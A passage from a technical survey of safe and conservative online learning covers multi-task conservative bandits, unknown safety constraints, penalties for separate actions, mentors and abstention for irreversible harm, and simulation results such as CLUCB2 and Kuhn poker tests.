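Blended rounds earn less than the default on average, so a company with many similar problems would like to share what it learns among them. In *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025), several agents, each with its own linear problem, work together to maximise their combined reward, and each must still meet the floor in every round.

*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* assumes more structure. The learner faces $M$ tasks with $d$ features each, and every task's weights combine the same $r$ patterns. With 100 tasks, 100 features and 2 patterns, estimating each task's weights separately takes at least 10,000 trials in total. With shared patterns and little noise, the paper's conditions require about 1,100 trials, or 11 per task, ignoring constants.

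Sharing reduces regret by a factor of about $d$, or 100 in this example, rather than the 700 implied by the paper's comparison of $\sqrt{rMT}$ with $dM\sqrt{T}$ for separate learners. The full bound also contains a factor $\sigma$, the largest singular value of the matrix of all the tasks' weights, which the paper treats as a constant. But the paper also assumes that each task's weights have at least some fixed length $l$, which forces $\sigma$ to be at least $l\sqrt{M/r}$. Substituting this gives a regret of order $M\sqrt{T}$, which still grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

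The safety guarantee also depends more heavily on the model. The algorithm uses blended actions only in its first stage. After that, it plays whichever action looks best without a separate safety check, because the theorem implies that its estimates are accurate enough by then. The proof assumes that the features of the chosen actions are independent draws from a normal distribution. Picking the best-looking action does not produce such draws, and the paper calls the assumption restrictive after the first stage.

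### When the safety rule is separate and unknown

In these linear problems, reward measures both benefit and safety. Sridharan and Yoo separate the two and compare the learner with the best safe action. An adversary may set the rewards. The learner sees the reward of every action but gets a noisy safety reading only for the action it takes. With high probability, every action the learner takes must satisfy the unknown safety rule.

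Their algorithm does the following in each round:

1. Keep every safety rule that is still consistent with the readings so far.
2. Let an ordinary online learner recommend an action that at least one of these rules permits.
3. Replace the recommendation with an action that all of the remaining rules permit, and play that.

The replacement may earn less than the recommendation, but it may also help to eliminate some of the rules. The complexity measure compares the two:

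$$V_\kappa = \text{reward lost by the replacement} - \kappa \times \text{uncertainty about its safety}.$$

The uncertainty is the difference between the highest and lowest safety readings that the remaining rules predict for the replacement, and $\kappa$ is the value assigned to information, in units of reward. The regret is at most the sum of $V_\kappa$ over all rounds, plus $\kappa$ times a term that is typically of order $\sqrt{T}$, plus the ordinary learner's regret.

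A drug with one unknown side-effect rate shows why this works for linear rules. Suppose side effects equal $f$ times the dose, $f$ is at most 1, and the limit is 0.2. Doses up to 0.2 are then known to be safe from the start. If the ordinary learner recommends a dose of 0.8, the algorithm scales it down by a factor of four to 0.2. At least one remaining rule permits a dose of 0.8, so that rule has $f \le 0.25$ and predicts side effects of at most 0.05 at the lower dose. The harshest rule has $f = 1$ and predicts 0.2, so the uncertainty at that dose is at least 0.15.

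In general, let $b$ be the limit and suppose the algorithm scales the recommendation by a fraction $\gamma$. The lost reward is at most proportional to $1-\gamma$, and the uncertainty is at least $(1-\gamma)b$. The lost reward is therefore at most the uncertainty times a constant over $b$, so whenever the algorithm gives up a lot of reward, it has a chance to learn a lot. For linear rewards and $d$ features, this gives regret of order $(d/b)\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms. Sridharan and Yoo say that the best earlier result for this problem was $T^{2/3}$. As $b$ approaches zero, the bound becomes useless because the only dose known to be safe is zero, which teaches the algorithm nothing.

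Their lower bound shows that the measure matters beyond its use in the proof. If, for some $\kappa$, the long-run average of $V_\kappa$ stays above zero however the algorithm chooses its replacements, then there are problems where even full knowledge of the safe actions is not enough to certify a better one. These problems meet the condition of their impossibility result, so regret is proportional to $T$. The result is asymptotic, so it gives no figure for a run of 1,000 rounds.

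If only the total violation matters, the learner can skip the third step and play the recommendations directly. For linear rules, the total violation then grows at most like $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors.

To keep every action safe, the learner must start with a set of possible rules that includes the true one, at least one action that all of these rules permit, and enough variation among the safe actions to tell the rules apart. With finitely many actions, for example, Sridharan and Yoo assume that any two possible rules differ by at least a fixed amount on some action that is safe from the start. The learner can then repeat informative safe actions until only one rule is left.

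Related methods rely on similar assumptions. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) assumes access to a strictly safe policy, because otherwise the learner's first policy might violate the safety constraint. *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (2023) notes that work on more flexible, nonlinear models typically also assumes that the best action is not at the safety limit.

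### Separate actions: accepting a few violations

Blending requires a continuous range of actions, and there is nothing halfway between two unrelated drugs. For such cases, Chen and colleagues replace the strict rule with a penalty. Each action has an average reward $\mu$ and an average risk $\nu$, and the risk should not exceed a limit $\ell$. If the best safe action earns $\mu^*$, each use of an action adds

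$$\max\{\mu^* - \mu,\; \nu - \ell\}$$

to the regret. Because the penalty takes the larger of the two shortfalls, a drug's extra benefit cannot cancel its extra harm.

Chen and colleagues use rates from a trial of a drug for rheumatoid arthritis, with a limit of 0.21 on the infection rate:

| Dose (mg) | Response rate | Infection rate | Penalty per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.360 | 0.160 | 0.109 |
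| 25 | 0.340 | 0.259 | 0.129 |
| 75 | 0.469 | 0.184 | 0 |
| 150 | 0.465 | 0.209 | 0.004 |
| 300 | 0.537 | 0.293 | 0.083 |

The 300 mg dose helps the most patients but causes too many infections, so the best safe dose is 75 mg.

Their algorithm uses optimistic estimates of both risk and reward. It keeps an action as long as the lower confidence bound on its risk is within the limit, and among these actions it plays the one with the highest upper confidence bound on reward. The amount of evidence needed to reject the 300 mg dose depends on how far its risk of 0.293 is above the limit of 0.21. For 50,000 patients, the main term of the bound allows about 570 patients on that dose and about 320 on 25 mg. An action whose risk is only slightly over the limit takes much longer to reject, but the penalty for each use is correspondingly small.

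This may be acceptable for nausea. For a fatal side effect it is not, because the algorithm begins by trying every action once.

### Judging safety by current beliefs

Bahar and colleagues apply a strict rule to separate actions, based on the learner's beliefs. In every round, the expected reward of the learner's random choice, given its prior beliefs and everything it has seen, must be at least that of the safe action.

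In one example, a learner has a safe action that earns 0 and four untried actions with expected rewards of 2, 1, −1 and −2. A single try reveals an action's reward. The learner first plays the action expected to earn 2 with probability 1/3 and the one expected to earn −1 with probability 2/3, which gives an expected reward of 0. If the action expected to earn 2 turns out to earn less than 0, it can no longer offset the expected loss from trying others, and the learner has to use the one expected to earn 1 instead. If that action also earns less than 0 before any other has turned out to earn more than 0, the learner must play the safe action forever, even though an untried action may be excellent.

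One success removes this danger, because the learner can then offset the expected loss from a riskier action. If one action is known to earn 1, the learner can play it with probability 2/3 and the action with an expected reward of −2 with probability 1/3, which keeps the expected reward of each round at 0. The learner then tries the riskier action after three rounds on average. The best long-run plan is therefore to pair any action that has a positive expected reward with the most promising of the negative ones. Bahar and colleagues prove this assuming that the distributions of the negative actions have a clear ranking.

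The guarantee holds only on average over the random choice. In the first round of the example, a person has a 2/3 chance of getting an action that the learner expects to be harmful. The guarantee also holds only if the prior is right. If actions like the one with an expected reward of −1 really average −3, the first mixture's expected reward is about −1.3, not the 0 that the learner calculates.

### When the assumed structure is wrong

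The linear guarantees have the same weakness, and the data may not show the problem before the learner plays an unsafe setting. Suppose the reward on the dial rises as before up to setting 0.5, where it is 0.7, and then falls to 0 at setting 1. Every setting above about 0.68 is unsafe. For 454 trials the results are consistent with a straight line. The learner then extends its safe range from 0.5 to 1 within about five trials, which are too few to distinguish the fall from noise, and plays a setting that earns nothing.

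Small errors also matter because the learner extrapolates from them. If the true reward at setting 0.1 is 0.01 above the line, the estimated slope is 0.1 too high, so the predicted reward at setting 1 is too high by the same amount, which is twice the permitted shortfall.

The arthritis data show how this could happen with real doses. A straight line through the infection rates at 25 mg and 75 mg falls to zero at about 200 mg, so a learner that used this line would classify 300 mg as very safe. The measured rate at 300 mg was 0.293, the highest of any dose. The high rate at 25 mg may be due to chance in a small trial, but a learner with equally little data could make the same mistake.

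Most work on misspecified models concerns regret. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) proves that any algorithm with optimal regret on perfectly linear problems has regret proportional to $T$ on some problems where only a few actions deviate from the linear model. When deviations are widespread, the paper's algorithm switches to UCB, which tries every action and so cannot guarantee safety in every round.

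Other results are more encouraging. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) identifies problems where regret is still of order $\sqrt{T}$ even though the linear model is badly wrong. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) handles models whose errors are small for good actions and larger for bad ones. Neither result guarantees that the action chosen in each round is safe.

The best evidence on safety comes from SafeOpt, a 2015 algorithm that replaces the straight line with a flexible curve (a Gaussian process). SafeOpt needs margins of error that hold everywhere on the curve, but Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation they knew of used a rule of thumb instead, such as two standard deviations. They ran SafeOpt with that rule 10,000 times on one test function, and 2,862 runs tried at least one unsafe setting. The type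 of curve was correct in this experiment, and only the margins were too narrow.

Valid margins require an upper limit on the function's norm, which measures the function's size and roughness and is hard to estimate from practical knowledge. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that such algorithms are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on this limit. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead uses data to compute a deliberately high estimate of the norm, and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm.

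Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm, LoSBO, whose safety depends on how steep the function can be and how large the measurement errors are, both of which engineers can often judge. Suppose the reward on the dial with the hidden drop changes by at most 1.5 per unit and each reading is accurate to within 0.01. The first safe step is then only 0.033. If every reading is exactly right, the learner passes the peak on its eighth step and then stops before 0.68, because it never assumes the rise will continue.

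If the true curve is steeper than the assumed limit, this guarantee fails too. The learner can't measure the steepness first because the settings it uses for those measurements would already have to be safe, as Fiedler and colleagues point out.

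## Mentors, abstention and practice phases for irreversible harm

The guarantees so far assume that one round can lose at most 1, so good results later can make up for any mistake. The loss from a fatal overdose has no such limit. Regret bounds grow in proportion to the largest possible loss, so they become useless once that loss is large enough.

Exponential weights, for example, has regret of at most about 1,070 over a million rounds with ten actions and rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose one bad choice can lose a million, as much as the learner could earn in the whole run. Rewards then range from −1,000,000 to 1, and the same proof gives a bound of about 1.07 billion, which allows a thousand such losses. Under bandit feedback, such a loss can come even earlier, because standard algorithms try every action at least once.

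Liaw and Plaut prove an extreme version of this. In their model, the loss from acting depends on the situation and has no upper limit. If the expected loss from acting in the first round is infinite, a learner that always acts in that round has infinite expected regret, however well it does afterwards.

### Practising where mistakes do no harm

In the learning with catastrophes model, the learner must never cause certain outcomes. It acts in episodes, and each episode produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a record of what the learner saw and did. A judge can examine any record, including an invented one, and decide whether the learner made a catastrophic decision. The learner can consult the judge before an episode but not during it, and a single catastrophe in a real episode counts as complete failure.

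The model assumes that some policy never makes a catastrophic decision, whatever the environment does. The judge therefore has to assess decisions, not just outcomes. If a bridge can collapse under a perfectly driven car, and the judge counts every collapse as a catastrophe, then no policy is guaranteed to avoid catastrophe and the assumption fails.

With unlimited access to the judge, the learner can run in a simulation of every possible environment before each episode. Whenever the judge finds a catastrophic decision, the record goes into the training data with a reward of −1, and the search starts again. The number of corrections is at most the number that a competent learning algorithm needs to find the best catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes. This bound doesn't depend on how rare catastrophes are, because the learner searches for them in simulation instead of waiting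 for them to happen.

Searching every possible sequence of observations is impractical, because an episode with 100 yes-or-no observations has about $10^{30}$ of them. Adversarial training replaces the search with an opponent that learns to set up situations in which the learner fails, but then the guarantee is only as good as the opponent. An opponent that succeeds in one game out of 1,000 still has a 37% chance of finding no failures in 1,000 games.

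A narrower model gives an explicit bound on the amount of practice. The learner has to choose one of $K$ policies for later use. During a practice phase, catastrophic choices do no harm, because they happen in a simulation or because people evaluate them without carrying them out. The payoff of a policy in a given situation is

$$R - \frac{C}{\tau},$$

where $R$ is its reward, at most $b$, $C$ is its probability of causing a catastrophe, and $\tau$ is the tolerance for risk. With $\tau = 10^{-6}$, a certain catastrophe cancels a million units of reward.

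If the learner practises on ordinary situations, a standard method finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, with probability at least $1-\delta$, after a number of trials of order

$$\frac{K\,(b + 1/\tau)^2 \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $b = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\tau = 10^{-6}$, this is about $10^{14}$ trials per policy, ignoring constants and the logarithm. A sharper analysis could reduce this to roughly $10^8$, but the learner would still have to wait for events that occur about once in a million trials.

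The learner can avoid a long wait for rare faults by practising mostly on dangerous situations. Suppose a robot drops its load only on icy ramps, and one situation in a million involves an icy ramp. If 10% of the practice takes place on icy ramps, the fault appears about once in ten trials. The learner then scales down each penalty, as in importance weighting, to reflect how rare icy ramps are in real use.

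For each policy, the learner needs a guess about where that policy's catastrophes would happen. The guess may be wrong, but it must give every dangerous situation at least $1/a$ of its true share. The learner also caps each penalty at $a(\varepsilon+b)$. The number of trials is then of order

$$\frac{K\,\bigl(b + a(\varepsilon + b)\bigr)^2 \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

which no longer depends on $\tau$. With $a = 10$, this is about 14,400 trials per policy. The cap doesn't hide a dangerous policy, because any policy it affects still has an average penalty of at least $\varepsilon + b$. Such a policy scores at most $-\varepsilon$, while a policy with no risk scores at least 0.

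The method requires at least one policy with no risk, a reasonable guess for every policy, and knowledge of how often each situation occurs in real use. A simulation that leaves out icy ramps would never reveal the robot's fault.

### Practice during an adversarial run

An adversarial version of the model drops the separate practice phase and lets rewards and risks change every round. The learner chooses an action at random, then with some probability treats the round as practice. It sees the action's reward and risk in a practice round but earns nothing, while in a real round it receives the payoff without seeing either.

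The learner should practise more often when its chosen action may be dangerous. The ideal probability of practice is

$$\min\left\{\frac{C}{z\tau},\; 1\right\},$$

where $z$ is the largest expected loss that the learner accepts in a real round. The learner doesn't know $C$, so the model gives it an overestimate of this probability each time. These overestimates may add up to at most a constant multiple of the true total.

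The learner runs Exp3 on the results of its practice rounds, with penalties capped at $z$. An action that needs frequent practice has a large average penalty, so Exp3 soon prefers the action that the model assumes is always safe. With $z = T^{1/6}$, the regret to the best action and the number of practice rounds are both of order

$$\sqrt{K\ln K}\;T^{5/6}.$$

Over a million rounds, $T^{5/6}$ is 100,000, whether the tolerance is $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-20}$.

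The tolerance still determines how safe the learner is. Each unit of catastrophe risk counts as a loss of $1/\tau$, so the total risk in real rounds is at most $\tau$ times the sum of $T$ and the regret. Over a million rounds, this limit is above 1 for $\tau = 10^{-6}$, which is no guarantee, but well under 1% for $\tau = 10^{-9}$, even with the constants included.

A low tolerance makes the overestimates much harder to provide. With $\tau = 10^{-9}$ and $z = 10$, an action with a one-in-100-million risk requires practice every time. Someone has to distinguish that action from a completely safe one before the learner takes either. A learner that knows nothing about the risks would have to practise in every round.

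### Asking a mentor

Plaut and colleagues replace the practice phase with a mentor. In each round the learner sees an input, such as a patient's X-ray, and either chooses an action or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of getting through the whole run:

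$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, a_t).$$

The product of the payoffs is a much stricter measure than their average. A learner with a payoff of 0.999 in each of 1,000 rounds has a nearly perfect average but only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout.

Regret here is the mentor's product of payoffs minus the learner's. Total regret should shrink to zero as the planned run gets longer, and the learner should ask the mentor in a shrinking share of rounds. The learner never sees the payoffs, because in practice people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

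To use the mentor's answers elsewhere, the learner relies on an assumption called local generalisation. Let $\pi^m(x)$ be the mentor's action for input $x$. For some constant $L$ and any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$\bigl|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\bigr| \le L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

In other words, reusing the mentor's answer for a similar input adds little risk. Suppose the mentor has decided how to treat a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and the next patient has a 3.1 mm spot. If $L$ is 0.01 per millimetre, copying the earlier decision lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.001. If the danger rises abruptly above 3 mm, size in millimetres is the wrong measure of similarity, and the two spots should count as far apart.

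Plaut and colleagues prove that local generalisation alone is not enough. If the number of questions grows more slowly than $T$, the worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into many equal sections. Each section has its own correct action, and an answer in one section gives no information about the correct action in the others. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and worst in the middle, so that nearby inputs still have similar payoffs.

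Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and $L = 1$, and the learner may ask 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections remain without an answer, and the learner guesses wrong in about half of them. It therefore takes about 450,000 wrong actions, each of which adds 0.000025 on average to the risk. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is about

$$e^{-450{,}000 \times 0.000025} = e^{-11.25},$$

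or one in 77,000. The number of sections has to be well below the number of rounds. With a million sections, a learner that was wrong every time would still have at least a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe, because each mistake would matter so little.

### Mentors whose policy is learnable

The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary online learner could learn. For two actions, Plaut and colleagues allow either of two conditions:

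- The class has finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. The inputs can then be adversarial.
- The class has finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every combination of actions. The inputs must then be random enough that no small region of the input space is too likely.

A mentor who treats every spot above some unknown size meets the second condition. Such rules have VC dimension 1, because none of them treats the smaller of two spots and leaves the larger one. Their Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can keep choosing sizes close to the unknown threshold.

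The learner uses a version of exponential weights that favours policies consistent with the mentor's answers. It asks the mentor in randomly chosen rounds to keep learning. It also asks whenever the current input is far from every stored input for which the mentor took the action the learner now proposes. The random questions limit the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the harm from each one.

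With one feature and a million rounds, the learner asks at random in 10% of rounds and treats an input as unfamiliar if the nearest relevant answer is more than 0.0001 away. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it makes about 100 mistakes. For $L = 1$, each adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, so the total is about 0.01. The general rates for $n$ features are $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ for regret and $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ for questions:

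| Features | Added risk of catastrophe | Questions in a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 250,000 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 720,000 |

The risk bound also has a factor of $\log T$, which is about 14 here. This raises the first row to 0.14 and the second to almost 0.9, and makes the third useless.

This guarantee bounds regret relative to the mentor, not the best action in hindsight. If the mentor always chooses the second-best treatment, a learner that copies it perfectly has zero regret by this measure. The learner couldn't identify the better treatment because it never sees a payoff. Like a safe default, the mentor is a trusted policy, but the learner can see it only by asking. The loss relative to that policy can shrink to zero because the learner imitates it and never experiments to find something better.

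### When a mistake changes every later state

In that model, an action can affect later inputs, but regret compares the mentor with the learner on the inputs the learner receives. Regret therefore leaves out the harm from receiving worse inputs than the mentor would have. Conservative reinforcement learning counts this harm, but without restarts it assumes that the learner can eventually leave any state. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption and allows infinitely many states.

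Regret here is the mentor's total reward minus the learner's when each runs separately from the same starting state. If the learner enters a trap in the first step, its regret includes everything the mentor earns afterwards. Comparing their actions only in the states the learner visits would miss this loss, because once the learner is trapped, no other action would earn more.

The method is almost the same as before, and the proof uses its safety guarantee to derive a guarantee about reward. Local generalisation now applies to the probabilities of the next state. With one feature and a million steps, the learner's mistakes change the probability of being in any given set of states by at most about 0.03, ignoring constants and logarithms. Even if such a change eliminates all later reward, the expected loss is at most about $0.03 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 30{,}000$.

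In general, the regret and the number of questions are both of order

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

up to logarithms. For ten features and a million steps, this is about 530,000, so the learner may still ask in more than half of the steps. Plaut and colleagues describe the algorithm as not ready for practical use. Besides these rates, it needs a perfect measure of whether a state is unfamiliar, which nobody has, and a costly computation over the class of policies. The comparison is again with the mentor, who may be far from optimal.

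### Doing better than an adviser

A learner can improve on its helper if it knows more about how the helper behaves. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, lets the learner hand a decision to an adviser, who then acts in its place. The adviser must meet two conditions in every state:

- It never takes an action that destroys long-term value, so it never enters a trap.
- It takes an optimal action with probability greater than some $\varepsilon > 0$.

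Such an adviser can perform badly. If ten treatments are all safe, a doctor who picks one at random meets both conditions for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.1. A learner that always delegated to this doctor would have regret proportional to the length of the run. Kosoy measures regret against the optimal policy, so the learner has to outperform the doctor.

The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the environment and the adviser's behaviour. From time to time it picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy under that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the adviser some chance of taking that action. If so, the action is safe, because the adviser never enters a trap. Otherwise the learner delegates to the adviser, whose choice helps it rule out hypotheses.

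Kosoy gives later rewards slightly less weight, so that about the first $h$ steps matter. The regret is of order $h^{3/4}$ and the number of delegations is of order $h^{1/4}$. Ignoring all other factors, a horizon of a million steps gives a regret of about 32,000 and about 32 delegations. But the full regret bound grows quickly with the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, two actions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and recoverable mistakes that lose little reward, the bound is informative only for horizons above about 55 million steps, even if the unspecified constant is 1.

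The guarantee also requires that the adviser never make an irreversible mistake. If a doctor occasionally prescribes a fatal dose, the learner may conclude that the dose is safe. In Plaut and colleagues' model, the mentor may make such mistakes, but the learner's guarantee is then no better than the mentor's record.

Some dangers require a weaker assumption, because even a careful adviser may be unable to stop them. Suppose that at each step a disaster has a 1 in 24 million chance of striking, until someone enters and confirms the right 30-digit binary code. The adviser types and deletes digits at random, but nearly always recognises a wrong code and sometimes confirms the right one. The adviser would need around a billion steps to find the code, so the disaster would almost certainly strike first.

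A learner with a short list of possible codes can enter each one in 30 steps and leave the confirmation to the adviser, so it can prevent a disaster that the adviser could not prevent alone. But for a code of $n$ digits, the known bound on the learner's risk falls only as $n^{-1/4}$. Ignoring constants, the bound is still about 0.4 for 30 digits.

### Abstaining when nobody can help

Liaw and Plaut study a learner that has no mentor but can always decline to act. It already has a policy that works well on familiar inputs. For each new input, it either runs this policy, which earns at most 1 but could lose any amount, or abstains and earns 0. When it abstains, it learns nothing about what the policy would have earned.

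The learner measures how unfamiliar an input is by its distance from a reference point where the policy is known to have a positive reward. The average reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Abstain if the input is outside a trusted region with a radius of about $\ln T$.
2. Divide the trusted region into small cells and keep an average of the policy's rewards in each.
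3. Run the policy in a cell unless the evidence shows that it loses reward there. Once it does, abstain in that cell from then on.

For a million rounds, the radius is about 14. With $L = 1$, the policy can lose at most about 14 in any round inside the trusted region. Later rewards can make up for such a loss, and the algorithm accepts it to find out where the policy works. The algorithm would be unsuitable if a loss of 14 meant that a patient died. A longer run also makes the trusted region larger, so it permits worse losses in a single round.

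The comparison is with the better choice for each input, whether that is running the policy or abstaining. The learner can therefore do better than both of the obvious defaults, always running the policy and always abstaining. With $n$ features, its regret is of order

$$T^{(n+1)/(n+2)}(\ln T)^{n+1} + T\,p_T,$$

where $p_T$ is the probability that an input falls outside the trusted radius, and the first term leaves out a factor that depends on $L$ and the noise. If 1% of inputs are that unfamiliar, abstaining on them can cost 10,000 over a million rounds.

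For any fixed distribution, the average regret per round approaches zero slowly. With one feature and a million rounds, the first term is about 1.9 million, ignoring constants. A learner that always abstained would have regret of at most a million, so the bound shows no benefit from learning until the run is much longer.

In ordinary classification, too, a learner that can decline to predict a label faces a tradeoff between wrong labels and needless abstentions. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) proves that for any $\beta$ between 0 and 1, an adversary can force either order $T^\beta$ wrong labels or order $T^{1-\beta}$ needless abstentions over $T$ rounds. With a million rounds and $\beta = 1/2$, that means about 1,000 wrong labels or 1,000 needless abstentions, ignoring constants. At $\beta = 0$, a learner that keeps its expected number of mistakes below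 a certain constant must abstain needlessly in a fixed share of rounds. This case applies when a single wrong label could be fatal, unless the learner has further information about which mistakes are harmless.

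## Tests in simulation, on recorded data and in live services

Many of the bounds in the earlier sections are larger than the most an algorithm could lose in a million rounds, so they don't show how much it would lose in practice. Experiments can show this for the problems they cover. In a simulation, the experimenter knows every action's true average and can calculate both the regret and how often the learner breaks the safety rule. Recorded data are more realistic, but they usually lack the results of actions that nobody took. Live use tests whether real users fit the theory's assumptions, but it rarely shows which action was best.

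### The cost of the percentage rule in simulations

Wu and colleagues simulated a default that earns 0.5 on average and four alternatives, one earning 0.6 and three earning 0.4. They compared Conservative UCB with ordinary UCB, BudgetFirst and Unbalanced MOSS, averaging about 4,000 runs for each point on their graphs. They varied α in one experiment, with runs of 10,000 rounds, and the length of the run in another, with α fixed at 0.1.

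With α = 0.1, Conservative UCB's average regret per round came close to UCB's in long runs. Not knowing the default's average made little difference. BudgetFirst was much more cautious. Its warm-up takes about 4,000 of the 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. Unbalanced MOSS had low regret, but it broke the rule in the early rounds because it limits only the final total.

Always playing the default has a regret of 1,000 over 10,000 rounds. The safety term in Conservative UCB's regret bound is above 5,000, even with the narrower of the paper's two margins of error, so the theorem alone could not have shown that the algorithm is useful here.

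The simulation is a mild test of safety, though. A learner that played the four alternatives equally often would earn an average of $(0.6 + 3 \times 0.4)/4 = 0.45$ per round, which is what the 10% rule requires. One default round makes up for trying a poor action, whereas an action with zero reward would require nine default rounds. Wu and colleagues also reported no violation rates, so their graphs show how much the rule reduces performance but not how much harm it prevents.

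In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, Kazerouni and colleagues measured how often the algorithms broke the safety rule. They simulated 100 actions with four random features each, made the tenth-best action the default, and averaged results over 1,000 runs of 40,000 rounds each. In the first 1,000 rounds, CLUCB never broke the rule for any α they tried. Ordinary linear UCB broke it in a significant share of those rounds, especially when α was small.

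CLUCB never broke the rule, partly because it began by playing only the default, which is always safe. Its regret per round stayed flat during this first phase, which lasted longer for small α, and then fell towards linear UCB's. For a problem with four features, the explicit bound allows about 56 million default rounds, far more than CLUCB played in the simulation.

To find out why conservative algorithms lose more than ordinary ones, Garcelon and colleagues gave Conservative UCB the true averages for its safety check only. Its regret then almost matched ordinary UCB's, so the percentage rule itself added very little regret in that simulation. Most of the extra regret came from the learner underestimating its safety budget and playing the default when the budget allowed an experiment.

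They then tested the two changes that make up CLUCB2, first on problems with ten unrelated actions. The actions' averages were random numbers between 0.25 and 0.75, the default was the fourth best, α was 0.05 and each run lasted a million rounds. They generated 70 such problems, ran each 40 times, and reported the one in which the full method helped least:

| Change to Conservative UCB | Reduction in regret |
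|---|---|
| Estimate the budget from the rewards received | 43% |
| Play the most promising action that passes the safety check | 12% |
| Both | more than 51% |

Wu and colleagues' suggestion of playing the action with the highest lower bound helped much less than the second change.

The order reversed in the least favourable of 70 linear problems, each with 30 actions and 100 features. Regret fell by 38%, almost all of it because of the choice of action. In a separate linear test, CLUCB2 played an action that was neither the default nor linear UCB's choice in about 39% of the first 5,000 rounds. CLUCB would have played the default in those rounds and learned nothing about the alternatives.

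The conservative algorithms never broke the rule in these simulations, while the ordinary ones had large early deficits. Garcelon and colleagues also tried reviewing the total only at intervals, in runs of 20,000 rounds. Regret approached UCB's as the reviews became rarer. A small difference remained even with a single review at the end, because the learner still rejected actions when its pessimistic estimate was too low to allow them.

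### Games against weak and changing opponents

Müller and colleagues tested their bandit version of Phased Aggression on Kuhn poker, a simplified game with three cards. Each player puts in a dollar, receives one card and can then bet or fold. The default is the equilibrium strategy, which does not lose on average if the players take turns going first.

The equilibrium strategy gives some actions zero probability, so Müller and colleagues restricted their learner to the others. The smallest probability that the default gives any of these remaining actions is then 1/3.

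They ran each match for 1,000 rounds and repeated it five times. The default and their algorithm never fell behind, and both won money from an ordinary bandit learner. They also tried several weak opponents:

| Opponent | Default alone | Ordinary learner | Müller and colleagues' algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bluffs with a jack | Wins nothing | Loses at first, then wins steadily | Matches the default, then wins steadily |
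| Raises only with a king | Wins nothing | Wins steadily from the start | Wins steadily after a delay |
| Plays at random in 5% of rounds, otherwise the equilibrium | Wins slightly less than the new algorithm | Loses throughout | Wins slowly |
| Plays at random in 50% of rounds, otherwise the equilibrium | Wins slightly less than the new algorithm | Eventually wins the most | Wins less than the ordinary learner |

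The last row shows the disadvantage of leaving actions out. Some actions that the equilibrium never takes are profitable against such a poor opponent, and only the ordinary learner can use them.

These results don't directly test the theorem. The paper's formula gives a regret bound $R$ above 1,500 for a game of this size. With that value, the algorithm would at first follow the ordinary learner in fewer than one round in 1,500. It would increase this share only after the default fell more than 3,000 behind, which is very unlikely in 1,000 rounds. The algorithm did move away from the default in the experiment, so Müller and colleagues apparently used a smaller $R$. The graphs also show expected winnings, which leave out the luck of the cards.

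Hu and colleagues tested COMPASS-Hedge, which learns from what every action would have earned, in a randomly generated game with 12 actions. The opponent alternated between two strategies over 50,000 rounds. They varied the quality of the default by blending the learner's equilibrium strategy with random play in five proportions, and ran 40 trials for each.

The average regret per round fell towards zero for every default, including the completely random one. Always playing a poor default lost a constant amount per round. Total regret divided by the square root of the number of rounds stayed roughly level, which fits the predicted rate of $\sqrt{T}$.

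This test, however, used a different condition for leaving the default. In the theorem, the learner waits until the default is $2R$ behind the best action, where $R$ is the current estimate of the ordinary learner's regret. In the test, it waited only until the default was $0.1R$ behind. At that point the ordinary learner may be as much as $R$ behind the best action, and so $0.9R$ behind the default. The phase may then end without a lead to cover later losses, so the proof that the loss to the default stays nearly constant no longer applies.

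### Jokes, classification and share prices

Garcelon and colleagues also used real ratings that 19,181 people had given the same 40 jokes, and fitted a linear model with 35 features to them. In each run, the learner recommended jokes to one randomly chosen person for 100,000 rounds. The default was that person's tenth-favourite joke, and α was 0.01. Averaged over 100 people, CLUCB2's regret was less than half of CLUCB's.

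The ratings are real, but the rewards in the experiment come from the fitted model plus random noise, so the experiment does not test what happens when rewards are not linear. It also assumes that a person does not tire of the jokes after hearing each one 2,500 times on average.

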